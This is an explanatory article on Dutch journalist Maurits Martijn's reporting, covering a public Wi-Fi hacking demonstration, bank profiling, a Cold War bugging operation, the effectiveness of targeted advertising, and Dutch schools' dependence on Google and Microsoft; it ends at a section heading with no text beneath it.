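# Maurits Martijn's journalism on data, algorithms and Big Tech

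## Who Martijn is and what he reported about data collection

Maurits Martijn is a Dutch journalist who writes about data, surveillance and the technology industry, mostly for De Correspondent, an online magazine funded by its members' subscriptions. He has reported on what can be learned about people from their phones and bank accounts, on a Dutch laboratory that built listening devices for the CIA, on whether online advertising works, and on how Dutch schools came to depend on Google and Microsoft.

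Rob Wijnberg, a former newspaper editor, launched De Correspondent with three co-founders in 2013, after raising a million euros from the public in eight days. The site runs no advertisements and caps the profit it pays out at 5 percent of revenue. By 2016 it had 46,000 paying members, according to *De Correspondent* (2016), its finalist's page at the Online Journalism Awards. Writers choose their own subjects, according to *Here’s how our correspondents make their journalism more collaborative*, published by the English-language sister site, The Correspondent. Full-time writers are expected to deliver roughly two long stories a month, plus follow-ups.

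Wijnberg also dropped the ideal of the detached reporter. His correspondents write in the first person, take sides once they have done the research, and show readers how they reached their conclusions. In *Time To Engage*, Harbers (2016) analysed 63 long stories that six of the correspondents published in 2014, including 15 by Martijn, and found that the writer's own experience, along with research and expert interviews, held the stories together. Martijn is often a character in his own reports and sometimes the test subject.

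Martijn first covered technology and surveillance. PressThink's *De Correspondent’s full-time writers and their beats*, a list on an American journalism blog, gives his mission as "Exposing that which is unseen". Dimitri Tokmetzis, who covered the security industry for De Correspondent, became his regular partner, and the two won several prizes for their research into digital data. Martijn later became deputy editor and kept writing. An undated biography on The Correspondent lists him in this post, but that site stopped publishing at the end of 2020, so the biography is weak evidence of what he does in 2026.

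### The public Wi-Fi report

In March 2014 Martijn published the report that made him known abroad. For it, he visited several Amsterdam cafés with Wouter Slotboom, an "ethical hacker", someone who breaks into systems to show people how weak those systems are. In the first café Slotboom put a black device, slightly larger than a pack of cigarettes, on the table and hid it under a menu. Phones and laptops at the time kept broadcasting the names of Wi-Fi networks they had joined before, and the device picked up those signals.

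The network names alone were enough to infer where visitors had been or were staying. One visitor, whom Martijn calls Joris (he changed every name except Slotboom's), had been to a McDonald's and a kart-racing track, and had probably spent a holiday in Spain, since many of his networks had Spanish names. Another had used the Wi-Fi at Heathrow airport and was probably staying at a particular Amsterdam hostel.

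Slotboom's device could also imitate a network that a phone already trusted. The phone then joined automatically, and everything it sent and received passed through Slotboom's equipment. Twenty phones and laptops joined in the first café. In the second, about twenty more joined within a couple of minutes, and the two men looked more closely. They could see phone models, operating system versions and which sites people had open. None of the operating systems they sampled was up to date. One man had the gay dating app Grindr on his phone. They didn't look into him any further, though Martijn thought it would have been easy to find out who he was. Another phone was sending a password to a server in Russia.

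They learned the most about a woman sitting ten feet away, whose name came up because she was using Delicious, a bookmark-sharing site. Martijn wrote in the English version on The Correspondent that in under 20 minutes they knew where she was born and had studied, that she liked yoga, that she had recently visited Thailand and Laos, and that she showed a marked interest in advice on saving a relationship.

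In the last café, Martijn asked Slotboom what he would do if he wanted to harm him. Martijn typed a random username and password into Microsoft's email site, and seconds later they appeared on Slotboom's screen. Slotboom then directed him to a copy of his bank's website. Within 20 minutes, Slotboom had Martijn's login details for email, Facebook, the bank and DigiD, the login Dutch residents use for government services. Slotboom said an attacker needed only 70 euros, average intelligence and some patience.

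The demonstration shows what one skilled person could do on one day, with a journalist who had agreed to be the victim. It doesn't show how common such hacking was, and Smithsonian Magazine's *All the Things a Hacker Can Find Out About You* pointed out that most coffee shops have no hacker in them. Hacking also contributed less to the portrait of the woman than it first appears. The network yielded her name, but much of the rest came from a search engine and bookmarks she had made public. The teaser for the English version also overstated the results. It said that in 20 minutes the hacker knew where "everyone else" was born, which schools they had attended and the last five things they had googled, but Martijn's text gives this kind of background for only one woman and doesn't describe anyone's search history.

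In a follow-up that July, which Harbers quotes, Martijn admitted that the hacker had done the fieldwork: "I could only sit and watch." He had since taken a course on how digital networks operate, and the follow-up was mostly about that course.

In The Correspondent's *How to safely use a public Wi-Fi network*, Martijn advised readers to stay off public networks altogether. He advised anyone who could not to use a VPN, an encrypted tunnel to a server they trust, and to stop their phone from joining networks automatically. In August 2015, a researcher at CWI, the Dutch national institute for mathematics and computer science, warned about insecure Wi-Fi on trains. Martijn was among those who discussed the issue on national radio, according to CWI's *Hannes Mühleisen in media about insecure wifi in trains* (2015).

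Much of what Slotboom did would fail today. In 2014 many websites and apps still sent data in readable form, or encrypted only the login page. Encrypted connections (the "https" in a web address) have since become the norm. The certificates a site needs for encryption became widely available for free from late 2015, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has labelled every unencrypted page "not secure". Whoever runs the network can usually still see which sites a phone contacts, but can't read the pages, messages or passwords. Martijn wrote that software could get round encryption fairly easily. The common tools then did so by keeping the browser on an unencrypted version of a page, and browsers now refuse to open many large sites that way. They also show a warning when a copy of a site appears at the real site's address. Newer phones also reveal fewer names of networks they have used before.

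Some risk remains. A fake bank page at a slightly different address fools people on any network, and some people click past warnings. The names of the sites and services that a phone contacts can still reveal something about its user, so the Grindr discovery remains more relevant than the stolen passwords. Encryption protects data only in transit, so the company at the other end still receives all of it, as intended.

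### What a bank can read in a payment account

In June 2014, Martijn wrote about one such company, ABN Amro, which is among the largest Dutch banks. The article's Dutch title means "How ABN Amro knows that you need a buggy". Three months earlier, the bank's competitor ING had caused a row with a plan to make money from its customers' payment data. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, the members of parliament Schouw and Verhoeven (2014) asked the government whether the examples ING had given were legal, including one that paired child benefit with a children's savings account and another about a cheaper energy or phone company. According to DutchNews.nl (2019), ING had to drop its plan to sell customer details.

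The child benefit example shows how a bank can infer things a customer never told it. If the benefits agency pays child benefit into an account, the household has a child. If it is the first such payment, the child is probably a baby, and the household will soon need a pram and perhaps a bigger car or a savings account. This is profiling, which means using data about a person to infer traits or predict behaviour, often to decide how to treat that person. Slotboom and Martijn had done the same by hand when they guessed at Joris's holiday. A bank can use software to do it for every customer at once, with far better data, because a payment account records where someone shops, travels, gives and borrows.

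ABN AMRO offered customers who had recently had a child a gift certificate for Prénatal, a chain of baby shops, if they opened a savings account. De Correspondent connected this with the earlier publicity about banks and customer data. ABN AMRO objected that it did not sell data or analyse payments to promote other companies' offers, and that this offer was its own. It issued a similar correction to the newspaper De Telegraaf, which had reported that the bank let third parties use transaction data to make personal offers.

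The denial left open whether the bank had used payments to find new parents for an offer of its own, and the bank did not explain how else it had found them. In June 2019 ING announced that it would make customers offers based on their payments, such as travel insurance for someone who had just bought a plane ticket. The Dutch privacy regulator asked banks to reconsider. When the broadcaster NOS began asking questions, ABN AMRO confirmed that it had used payment data to send customers personalised offers for its own products. It paused the practice pending talks with the regulator. This supports the article's larger claim that a bank could infer its customers' needs from their accounts and act on them, though it does not prove that payments lay behind the baby-shop offer of 2014. Nor does it show whether offers aimed in this way sell much more, a question Martijn took up for online advertising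 in 2019.

### Operation Easy Chair

Martijn won his best-known prizes for a story about an older kind of surveillance. He wrote "Operatie Leunstoel" ("Operation Armchair", or "Easy Chair" in the English version) with Cees Wiebes, a retired intelligence analyst and author of books on espionage, and De Correspondent published it in September 2015. It began with a school friend of Martijn's who had found, among his parents' things, a letter describing secret work for the CIA and a cigarette lighter engraved with an armchair.

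In 1952 an American technician found a listening device inside a carved wooden eagle in the US ambassador's residence in Moscow. It had no battery or wires and worked only while somebody beamed radio waves at it, which made it very hard to detect. The Americans wanted a similar bug, and Martijn and Wiebes established that the CIA, through the Dutch security service of the day, had asked a small radar laboratory on the Dutch coast for help. After six years of work, the laboratory's bug went into the leg of a walnut desk that the Soviet embassy in The Hague had ordered in 1958.

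The evidence is unusually good for a story about secret services. The present Dutch intelligence agency first refused to release its papers, but on appeal it handed over 50 pages, which confirmed how the bug had got into the embassy. A 95-year-old former employee of the laboratory, who had planted bugs himself, confirmed much of the rest by telephone. Crypto Museum, a Dutch site on the history of codes and espionage, credits De Correspondent with identifying the laboratory. The only earlier clue was a paragraph in one book that did not name it. Martijn and Wiebes also reported conflicting testimony from a former Dutch agent, who told them that the bugs had worked poorly. In the version on The Correspondent, they concede that they never found out what the laboratory went on doing for the CIA until the early 1990s. In 2016 the story won De Loep and the VOJN award, both for investigative journalism.

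### The case against "nothing to hide"

To listen to one room, that operation took a laboratory, two secret services and a furniture maker who at first refused to cooperate. Martijn's next big project was about surveillance of everybody. He and Tokmetzis drew on years of their reporting for *Je hebt wél iets te verbergen* ("You do have something to hide", 2016). They learned to break into phones and computers, and they questioned senior officials and data traders. In the book, they argue that privacy is the most threatened human right of our time. It became a bestseller, and a new edition followed.

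The book's argument starts with who collects data. The description of the new edition follows a single visit to a friend. Facebook has a record of whom you saw, the Dutch tax authority of how you got there, Apple of how long you stayed, and Amazon of what you said. Google had signs of the plan beforehand. The tax authority is probably included because it used images from number-plate cameras to check on drivers of company cars, until the Dutch Supreme Court stopped it in 2017. The list therefore covers the state as well as companies, and most of the records are by-products of services that people use willingly. When Martijn spoke about the book in February 2017, at an evening on Eindhoven's plans to become a "smart" city, the Nieuwe Instituut's *Yes, You Do Have Something to Hide* (2017) also listed local government as a collector.

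The next step is inference, which Martijn's own cases show best. Someone can infer a holiday from a dull list of old Wi-Fi networks, or a baby from an equally dull bank transfer. People therefore reveal more than the data they hand over, and they cannot easily tell how much more.

Martijn reports several kinds of harm. A thief with someone's passwords can empty their bank account. A stranger can learn about a man's sexuality or a woman's troubled relationship without that person choosing to share it. An organisation can treat people differently because of a guess about them, which may be wrong. A wrong guess about a pram does little harm, but a wrong guess does a great deal of harm when a government uses software to pick out people to investigate for fraud.

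The usual reply to all this is "I have nothing to hide", but its defender can make a better argument without claiming to have no secrets. They can say that they have made a reasonable trade, and ask why an honest customer should object. Software rather than a nosy neighbour goes through the data, most people never notice any loss, and they get something useful in return. For example, ABN AMRO reminded customers who had come home from abroad that their bank card was still set for use worldwide, which helps to prevent fraud. According to the bank, a large majority of customers appreciated its messages and offers, and anyone who did not could switch them off. The law also requires some profiling. ABN AMRO's *Profiling and the use of advanced technologies* lists the duty to look out for unusual transactions.

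Martijn and Tokmetzis answer in their title that you do have something to hide, and the reporting suggests why. The woman in the café had made her bookmarks public herself, and presumably each of them seemed harmless to her. But she had not agreed to let a stranger read them together and conclude that her relationship was in trouble. People can make a sensible trade only if they know what they are giving up, and with profiling they mostly do not. An off switch is little help to customers who don't know that the bank is reading their payments. Having nothing to hide also doesn't protect people from being wrongly profiled as fraudsters. And whether a fact needs hiding depends on who learns it. A man may be open with his friends about using a dating app and still have good reason to keep it from an employer or a hostile official.

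This refutes the slogan but weakens the idea of a trade less, because a defender can accept every point and ask only for clearer notices and a real choice. The remaining disagreement is over whether privacy is a possession or a human right. If it is a possession, informed people may sell theirs, and the contentment of most customers supports the bank's case. Martijn and Tokmetzis hold that it is a human right, in which case the majority's contentment does not override the objection of a customer who minds.

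## Does targeted advertising work? The 2019 investigation with Jesse Frederik

In 2019 Martijn and Jesse Frederik, who wrote about economics for De Correspondent, asked whether personal data helps companies sell more. People who consider giving up privacy a fair trade and people who consider privacy a right mostly agree that it does. Martijn and Frederik's article, "The new dot com bubble is here: it's called online advertising", is about targeted advertising, in which software uses data about people to choose who sees an ad. Companies spent more than $273 billion on digital ads in 2018. Martijn and Frederik argue that most of these companies had no good idea what they got for the money, and that the ads did far less than the companies believed.

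According to a note under the English version on The Correspondent, both men worked on the piece, but Frederik narrates it. Martijn shares responsibility for the argument, but Frederik is the "I" who interviews economists from Yahoo, Google and eBay and admits he once thought the tech giants were all-knowing.

### Buyers who were coming anyway

Frederik explains the central idea with a pizzeria that hires three teenagers to hand out coupons. One of them appears to bring in far more customers than the other two, but he hands out his coupons in the pizzeria's waiting area. His results reflect a selection effect, meaning purchases or clicks that follow an ad but would have happened without it. The advertising effect consists only of those that happen because someone saw the ad.

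Targeting software can also direct ads to people who would have bought anyway. If Amazon pays Facebook for clicks, the software looks for people who are likely to click on Amazon's ads, and many of those are Amazon's regular customers. As the software gets better at finding likely buyers, the ads can seem to produce more sales without adding any.

An experiment can separate the two effects. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook runs one. Facebook randomly splits an advertiser's target group into a test group and a control group. Whenever the ad wins the automatic auction for a slot on a control group member's screen, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead. The software still selects likely buyers in both groups, so the ad is the only difference between them.

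Frederik's main example comes from these experiments. A large retailer seemed to gain one buyer for every 1,490 times it showed an ad, but the experiment found that it gained only one for every 14,300. For every million times the ad was shown, about 671 people appeared to buy because of it, but only about 70 did. The other 601, or 90 percent, would have bought anyway.

These numbers match one of the campaigns in the paper, but Frederik misread the units. Gordon and colleagues counted the people who saw the campaign, not the number of times its ads were shown. They also multiplied every purchase rate by a secret number to protect the advertisers, so neither "one in 1,490" nor "one in 14,300" is a real frequency. The ratio of roughly ten to one still holds, but it is very uncertain. Among people who saw this retailer's ads, the effect on purchases could plausibly have been anything from a 0.3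 percent fall to a 6 percent rise. At the top of that range, the ads would have accounted for about a quarter of the apparent buyers rather than a tenth.

The article also reports that in seven of the 15 Facebook experiments, the advertising effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the 2018 version of the paper, this was true of six of the 14 campaigns that tracked purchases, and two of those six passed a looser statistical test. The fifteenth campaign tracked visits to a web page and had a clear effect.

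Frederik is right that selection outweighed advertising in most of the campaigns, but he leaves out the ones in which the ads worked well. Among people who saw one online shop's ads, purchases were about five and a half times what they would have been without the ads, and hardly any of the apparent effect was selection. A retailer's ads raised purchases by 73 percent. The 15 campaigns were also not a representative sample, and Gordon and colleagues excluded advertisers who were "retargeting", which means showing ads to people who have already looked at a product. The experiments therefore did not test the kind of advertising in Frederik's most familiar example, in which ads for a dress follow you around the internet after you put it in an online basket.

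The paper better supports another of the article's claims, that the industry's usual measurements are misleading. Gordon and colleagues set the control groups aside and tried to estimate the true effects with statistics alone, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. They had people's age, sex and activity on Facebook, and a score summarising thousands of facts about their behaviour. In half of the campaigns, every method got the increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three. In the worst case, the experiment showed an increase of 2.4 percent, and the closest statistical estimate was 1,306 percent.

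### What eBay's ads earned

The article tells the story of Steve Tadelis, an economist at Berkeley who went to work at eBay for a year in 2011. Consultants told him that eBay's most successful ads were the ones it bought on its own name. When somebody googled "eBay", Google put a paid link to eBay at the top of the results, and according to the consultants this earned eBay at least $12.28 for every dollar it spent. Tadelis suspected that without the paid link, the same people would click on the free link just below it. He could check this when eBay stopped buying its name on Bing and Yahoo during a dispute over prices. The visitors came through the free links instead. eBay had been spending about $20 million a year on such ads.

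eBay then let him switch off its Google ads in a third of the United States, including ads on ordinary words like "shoes" and "shirts". The marketing department expected sales to fall by at least 5 percent, and almost nothing happened. Tadelis calculated that eBay lost about 63 cents of every dollar it spent on search ads, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of $1.24 to a loss of $0.03. (Losing more than a dollar would mean that the ads drove customers away, so the pessimistic end is not very realistic.)

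The $12.28 and the 63 cents are about different ads. The consultants' $12.28 was for ads on eBay's own name. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, discuss an earlier version of the eBay study and explain that the regional test measured ads on ordinary keywords. They report a similar loss from that version, 68 percent, but the range of uncertainty extended to a profit of 16 percent. So there is very good evidence that ads on eBay's own name were a waste, but weaker evidence that its other search ads lost money.

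An obvious objection is that eBay was unusually famous. Few people google the name of a shop they have never heard of, and a small shoe shop does not appear near the top of Google's free results for "shoes". *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015), the eBay economists' own paper, supports this objection. Ads on ordinary keywords did influence new and infrequent customers, but the average return was negative because most of the money went on regular customers, whom the ads did not influence. A company with few regular customers could easily get the opposite result. This is the most important omission from Frederik's account of eBay.

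### Why a million people may not be enough

Randall Lewis ran ad experiments at Yahoo before he moved to Google and then Netflix. He and Justin Rao analysed 25 of these experiments, in which large American retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million. Despite their scale, most of them did not settle whether the ads were profitable.

Lewis and Rao describe a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person, for a shop that keeps half of every sale as profit. To earn a healthy 25 percent return, the campaign must bring in 17.5 cents of profit per person, which takes 35 cents of extra sales. People spend an average of $7 at the shop over the two weeks of the campaign, but most buy nothing and a few spend hundreds of dollars, so the standard deviation, which measures the spread, is $75. The experiment has to detect a 35-cent increase in average spending despite that variation.

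With N people in each of the two groups, the expected strength of the evidence is:

t = √(N/2) × (0.35 / 75)

A t-statistic of about 3 is enough to detect the effect reliably. It is 3.3 with a million people in each group but drops to about 1 with 100,000, and the test would then miss this very profitable campaign 74 percent of the time. Because the t-statistic grows with the square root of the group size, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Telling a 10 percent return from breaking even means detecting less than three cents of extra sales per person, which by the same formula would take roughly 129 million people in each group.

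Only ten of the 25 experiments were big enough to show reliably whether the ads had any effect, and only three could distinguish a 50 percent return from breaking even. For the median campaign, the range of plausible returns was about 100 percentage points wide. The paper appeared in a journal in 2015 under a milder title, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, with this result unchanged.

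Lewis and Rao's work is good evidence for Frederik and Martijn's claim that advertisers don't know what their ads earn, but poor evidence that the ads lose money, since even an excellent investment can show no clear effect in a test on 200,000 people. Some of the six Facebook campaigns without a clear effect on purchases may likewise have made a profit. Lewis and Rao also warn that their results do not necessarily apply to small firms or new products, where one would most expect people to learn something new from an ad.

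### Why nobody checks

Frederik argues that companies keep paying for ads despite such unreliable figures because their marketing departments want large budgets. The company itself wants to know whether its ads make money, but the television, print and digital teams compete for the marketing budget, managers often can't judge the statistics, and the team with the highest number gets the money. David Reiley, who used to lead Yahoo's economics team, told Frederik that "bad methodology makes everyone happy": the seller of the ad, the buyer, the buyer's boss and the agency. A man who evaluated Yahoo's own marketing admitted to Lewis that he added or removed data when his model gave the "wrong" result. When Tadelis wanted to test another kind of advertising at eBay, the manager in charge agreed but said in advance that he would not believe a bad result.

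These are good stories, but they all come from economists who run advertising experiments, and no marketer responds to them. The most systematic evidence comes from Rao's time at Microsoft. After newspapers widely covered the eBay study, companies' advertising on their own names on Bing fell by only 10 percent. Frederik takes this as proof that most businesses were determined to waste their money. Some surely were, but a company may also buy its own name to keep a competitor from taking the top spot, which is a sensible reason to keep paying for clicks that would otherwise be free.

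Several readers in the industry agreed with the article. The marketing writer Nigel Hollis, in *Why online advertising is like a $273 billion-dollar cult*, accepted that companies waste much of their digital spending and added that too many of them do not want to hear it. Search Engine Journal's *Digital Advertising Is Not the Next Internet Bubble* rejected the comparison with the dot-com years but conceded that reaching the right person with the right message at the right time is nearly impossible at scale.

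*Advertising Is A Bubble*, a 2020 post on the blog DSHR, added more cases. Procter & Gamble, with the world's biggest advertising budget, cut its online ads and kept growing. JPMorgan cut the number of web addresses that carried its ads from 400,000 to about 5,000 and apparently lost no traffic. The New York Times stopped behavioural targeting on its European pages, and its advertising revenue there did not fall. These cases are suggestive, but none is an experiment. Procter & Gamble might have grown faster without the cuts. Frederik and Martijn criticised eBay's consultants for simply comparing weekly spending with weekly sales. If that criticism is right, it calls for equal caution about these before-and-after comparisons, which suggest the opposite conclusion.

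### What the tracking data is worth

The best evidence against the article came later, from a much larger experiment. In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) studied more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram to find out what "offsite" data adds. This is the data Meta gets from other companies about what people do on those companies' websites and apps. The researchers first measured how many extra customers the ads brought in, and then how many the same campaigns would bring in if Meta could not use offsite data to decide who sees them.

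At the median, an extra customer cost $38.16 with the offsite data and $49.93 without it, an increase of 31 percent. Because the study was a randomised experiment, it measured only customers the ads brought in, so the selection effect cannot explain the difference. Ads using offsite data also won more long-term customers per dollar, and losing the data hurt small advertisers most.

Meta had an obvious interest in the result, and two of the four authors worked there when the Becker Friedman Institute published *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta* (2022), a summary of an earlier version. The design is still much stronger than anything behind the $12.28. It leaves open whether the ads were profitable, because a firm that pays $38 for a new customer profits only if it earns more than that from them. It also measures only what offsite data adds to the targeting Meta can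 already do with people's activity on Facebook and Instagram.

DSHR cites a study by Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University that seems to contradict this. It found that targeting with cookies raised a publisher's revenue by only 4 percent. But Acquisti measured what the website earned from showing ads, while Wernerfelt and colleagues measured what the advertiser got for its money. Both findings can be right if most of the benefit goes to advertisers and the companies between them and publishers.

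In 2019 Frederik could fairly write that nobody knew whether all this invasion of privacy worked as advertised. There is now a reasonable answer for Meta's ads, where the data helps by a useful but unspectacular amount.

### The dispute with Zuboff

Some critics of the technology companies fear an effect far greater than a useful but unspectacular one. Shoshana Zuboff, a professor at Harvard, coined the term surveillance capitalism for an economy that profits from collecting behavioural data to predict and steer what people do. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes how companies collect more data than they need to run their services, use the surplus to predict what people will do, and sell those predictions, mainly to advertisers. In her account, they then start to push people towards the profitable outcome, because the surest way to predict behaviour is to influence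 it. She warns that humans could lose "the will to will".

Frederik and Martijn reply that if the platforms could steer people like this, economists would have a much easier job, and Lewis would not have needed millions of people to find an effect. Garrett Johnson, another former Yahoo economist, complained to Frederik about the "magical thinking" around Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns. He objected to the idea that it had hacked people's brains and could send them off a cliff like lemmings.

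This is convincing against the idea of mind control, but it only affects the last step of Zuboff's argument, and the article's own evidence supports an earlier one. When software shows an ad mostly to people who were going to buy the product anyway, it has predicted their behaviour correctly. The advertiser gains little from this, but for someone worried about how much companies can infer about people, a large selection effect is a sign that the inferences are good.

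The experiments also measure only whether people buy something or visit a page within a few weeks of seeing an ad. They don't measure how people are affected by years of using a feed built to hold their attention, which is also part of Zuboff's complaint. And a company doesn't need much power over any one person to profit from a large audience. Lewis and Rao give the example of an ad that costs half a cent to show, for a product that earns $30 per sale. The ad breaks even if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy, or 10,000 people in an audience of 60 million.

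The case for privacy that Martijn and Tokmetzis made in their book also doesn't depend on whether ads work. The woman in the Amsterdam café lost control over who knew about her relationship, though nobody was trying to sell her anything. If tracking were useless to advertisers, the case for tracking would be weaker still, because people would be giving up their privacy for nothing. Frederik and Martijn call the collection of data a privacy violation even while they doubt that it pays. The result on Meta's ads makes limiting tracking a harder choice, because it means that small businesses bear much of the cost.

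Companies also use the data they collect for advertising for other purposes, and experiments on ads can't show whether that is acceptable. According to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*, Meta has started using data from other businesses about people's activity to choose the posts in their feeds and to shape its AI's answers. It is also removing the setting that let users disconnect this data.

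### Has the bubble burst?

Google's and Facebook's advertising revenue has grown since the article appeared. According to the article, Google took in $116 billion from advertising in 2018 and Facebook $54.5 billion. For 2025, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported more than $290 billion, about two and a half times as much, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, reported more than $190 billion, about three and a half times as much.

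This growth doesn't prove that the ads work, since Frederik and Martijn argue that companies keep paying without knowing whether they do. But it does count against calling online advertising a bubble. The dot-com bubble burst when investors noticed that the companies they owned were not making money. Frederik describes advertisers who don't want to find out that their ads don't work, and who keep spending even when somebody shows them, which explains well why spending would not collapse. The article's text never predicts a crash or says what might cause one, so its argument doesn't fully support its title. Wernerfelt and colleagues' results also suggest that spending may have grown partly because $38 is a good price for a new customer for many of the businesses that advertise on Meta.

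## Google and Microsoft in Dutch schools

A school that doubts Google or Microsoft can't leave as easily as eBay switched off its ads in a third of the United States, because the school's lessons, files and logins may all run through one of the two companies. On 15 June 2021 De Correspondent published an article by Martijn on their hold over education. Its Dutch title means roughly that education will dance to the tune of Google and Microsoft as long as it builds no apps of its own.

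Researchers have since cited the article in two publications from 2025. *Verantwoording Praatplaat Digitale afhankelijkheid in beeld* is a source list from the Rathenau Instituut, a public institute that studies technology and society. *Afhankelijkheid en autonomie ten opzichte van bigtech-dienstverlening in het funderend onderwijs*, by De Moor, Boiten and colleagues, is a study by the research firm Dialogic for the education ministry. The article's title claims that the two companies set the terms for education and that education should build its own software. Neither publication describes what the article contains, so it is safe to credit Martijn only with the claims in the title. Even these need some care, because the teaser for his Wi-Fi report and the title of his advertising article both made stronger claims than the texts below them.

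### The dispute over Google's education software

When Martijn's article appeared, Dutch schools were waiting to hear whether they could legally keep using Google. European privacy law requires an organisation to assess the risks before handling personal data in a way that could seriously harm people's privacy. Two Dutch universities and the justice ministry had commissioned such assessments of Google's office software, including the package for schools, now called Google Workspace for Education. The assessors found eight high risks.

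The main problem was metadata, the records of how people use the software. Google claimed the right to decide why it collected these records and to change the terms without asking. According to *Update DPIA Report Google Workspace for Education* (2021), schools could not limit Google to purposes they had approved, and Google reserved the right to ask pupils for consent to new, as yet unknown purposes.

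The central government had not yet started using Google's package, so it could ask the Dutch privacy regulator for a ruling in advance. Schools could not use that procedure because many already used Google's software every day. SURF and SIVON, the cooperatives through which universities and schools buy software, asked the regulator for advice instead.

The regulator concluded that Google's handling of the data could not be lawful while it was so unclear what Google did with them. The education ministers called this unacceptable in *Digitale leermiddelen* (Ministerie van OCW, 2021), a letter to parliament dated 8 June. They did not tell schools to stop using Google, but they expected the company to fix the problems before the new school year. SURF and SIVON looked into what would happen if it did not.

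Martijn's article came out a week later. On 8 July the ministers announced an agreement in a second letter, also published as the Ministerie van OCW's *Digitale leermiddelen* (2021). Google promised contractual, organisational and technical measures against all eight risks, and further talks about ChromeOS, the operating system on the cheap Chromebook laptops that many pupils use. SIVON's *Continuing to use Google Workspace for Education?* (2021) told schools to change their settings, accept Google's new terms and carry out their own privacy assessment. One university and three universities of applied sciences expected to stop using Workspace before the end of the year.

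Google did not deliver the measures until June 2023, after which SURF and SIVON no longer saw high risks. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief resultaten DPIA op Google Workspace for Education en Chromebooks ChromeOS* (2023) summarises the original complaint as a lack of openness about which data Google collected and what it did with them.

The dispute partly supports Martijn's diagnosis. Google changed its terms once schools, universities and the government negotiated together, so it could not dictate everything. But schools kept using software that the regulator considered unlawful in its existing form, and their best hope was that the supplier would improve it in time. The agreement may also have deepened their dependence, because reducing the privacy risks weakened one of the strongest reasons to leave. School boards later told de Moor and colleagues that a concrete privacy breach would make them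 urgently reconsider using Big Tech.

### How schools become locked in

Vendor lock-in means that a customer can't leave a supplier without high cost or disruption. In schools it starts with low prices. Google lists its Education Plus package at $6 per user per year. Microsoft charges about €70 for a staff licence that would normally cost at least €140, and schools can add their pupils for free. SURF, SIVON and other public-sector buyers helped negotiate these terms, which save schools money but make it very hard for a newcomer to compete on price.

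Pupils also use their Google or Microsoft accounts to log into separate products, such as the arithmetic program Rekentuin. More than 1.2 million pupils have a Microsoft licence, but nobody knows how many of them use Word or Teams. People in the sector told de Moor and colleagues that many of the licences, especially in primary schools, are used mainly for logging in. A school like this could stop using Word and still need Microsoft for its pupils to log into their arithmetic program.

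Schools also lose the knowledge they would need to leave Google or Microsoft. About a third of Dutch school boards run only one school, and many boards outsource their IT. Staff get used to one system, and boards report that poor digital skills and stress make any change difficult. When boards buy new software, they often require it to work with their existing Google or Microsoft package. The IT firms said they would not push an alternative unless a school asked for one, and a school that has outsourced its expertise is unlikely to ask.

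Every connection between products makes the package more convenient and harder to leave. *Anders organiseren met ICT*, a collection of Dutch essays, describes Prowise GO, a Dutch product that promises primary schools a complete online learning environment "without IT worries". It does so by linking practice software to Google's and Microsoft's infrastructure. BigBlueButton, an open-source program for video lessons, by contrast, works with the learning platform Moodle but not with the other platforms that Dutch schools use, so most schools can't realistically adopt it. The law gives schools the right to take their data elsewhere, but they have to export mail, calendars and files separately and then set everything up again.

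Much of the dependence is indirect, so a school could cancel every contract with Google and Microsoft and still depend on them through other suppliers. Magister, which many secondary schools use for timetables, marks and learning materials, runs on Microsoft's cloud, as does the login service of Basispoort, a foundation that gives 1.5 million pupils access to their digital lessons. About 8,000 schools use software from Gynzy, which runs on Google's cloud.

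These restrictions can arise without bad faith. De Moor and colleagues found that school boards often create them themselves, by choosing software for its quality, reliability and price. They also rated Google and Microsoft well on efficiency, security and compliance. Microsoft's security team probably protects a single primary school with no IT staff better than the school could protect itself. The metaphor in Martijn's title describes the schools' weak position more accurately than how they got there.

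### How many schools depend on them

De Moor and colleagues collected the available figures, which come from very different kinds of evidence:

| What the figure covers | Google | Microsoft | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools using the package, 2020 | 45% primary, 32% secondary | 79% primary, 83% secondary | Poll of 443 schools |
| Schools using the package, 2021 | 52% primary, 36% secondary | No figure | Google privacy assessment |
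| Share in teaching, 2025 | 60–80% | No figure | Estimates from interviews |
| School boards using it for administration, 2025 | No figure | About 95% | Estimates from interviews |

Many schools use both, typically Google in the classroom and Microsoft in the office. The figures suggest growth, but the older ones are counts of schools and the newer ones are estimates by IT firms, experts and buyers, so they can't be compared directly. The shares of Teams, Google Meet, Zoom, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini in Dutch schools are unknown.

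The ministry also had the researchers leave out hardware. This is a serious gap, because the people they interviewed attributed Google's strength in teaching mainly to Chromebooks, and the parliamentary motion behind the research had named Chromebooks.

The Rathenau Instituut likewise found few recent figures and little academic research. It built its overview of digital dependence partly from journalism, including Martijn's article, and did not aim to measure how many schools use which products. The overview shows that his article influenced the debate, but it doesn't independently confirm that he was right. The Dialogic study is better evidence, because Dialogic interviewed suppliers and ten school boards and compared the products. Dialogic concluded that most boards depend on Google and Microsoft and would not switch of their own accord.

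They also considered whether the American government might force the companies to cut off a service, a danger few people took seriously in 2021. In May 2025, they write, Microsoft shut the email account of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague because of American sanctions. Microsoft replied that the sanctions were against one person, not the Netherlands. De Moor and colleagues judged that an interruption would do schools great harm and had become more likely, but not likely enough to count as a "risky strategic dependence" in the government's terms. The government warned in its response, the Ministerie van OCW's *Digitale leermiddelen* (2026), that other countries could use the dependence to exert pressure.

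### Would apps of its own free education?

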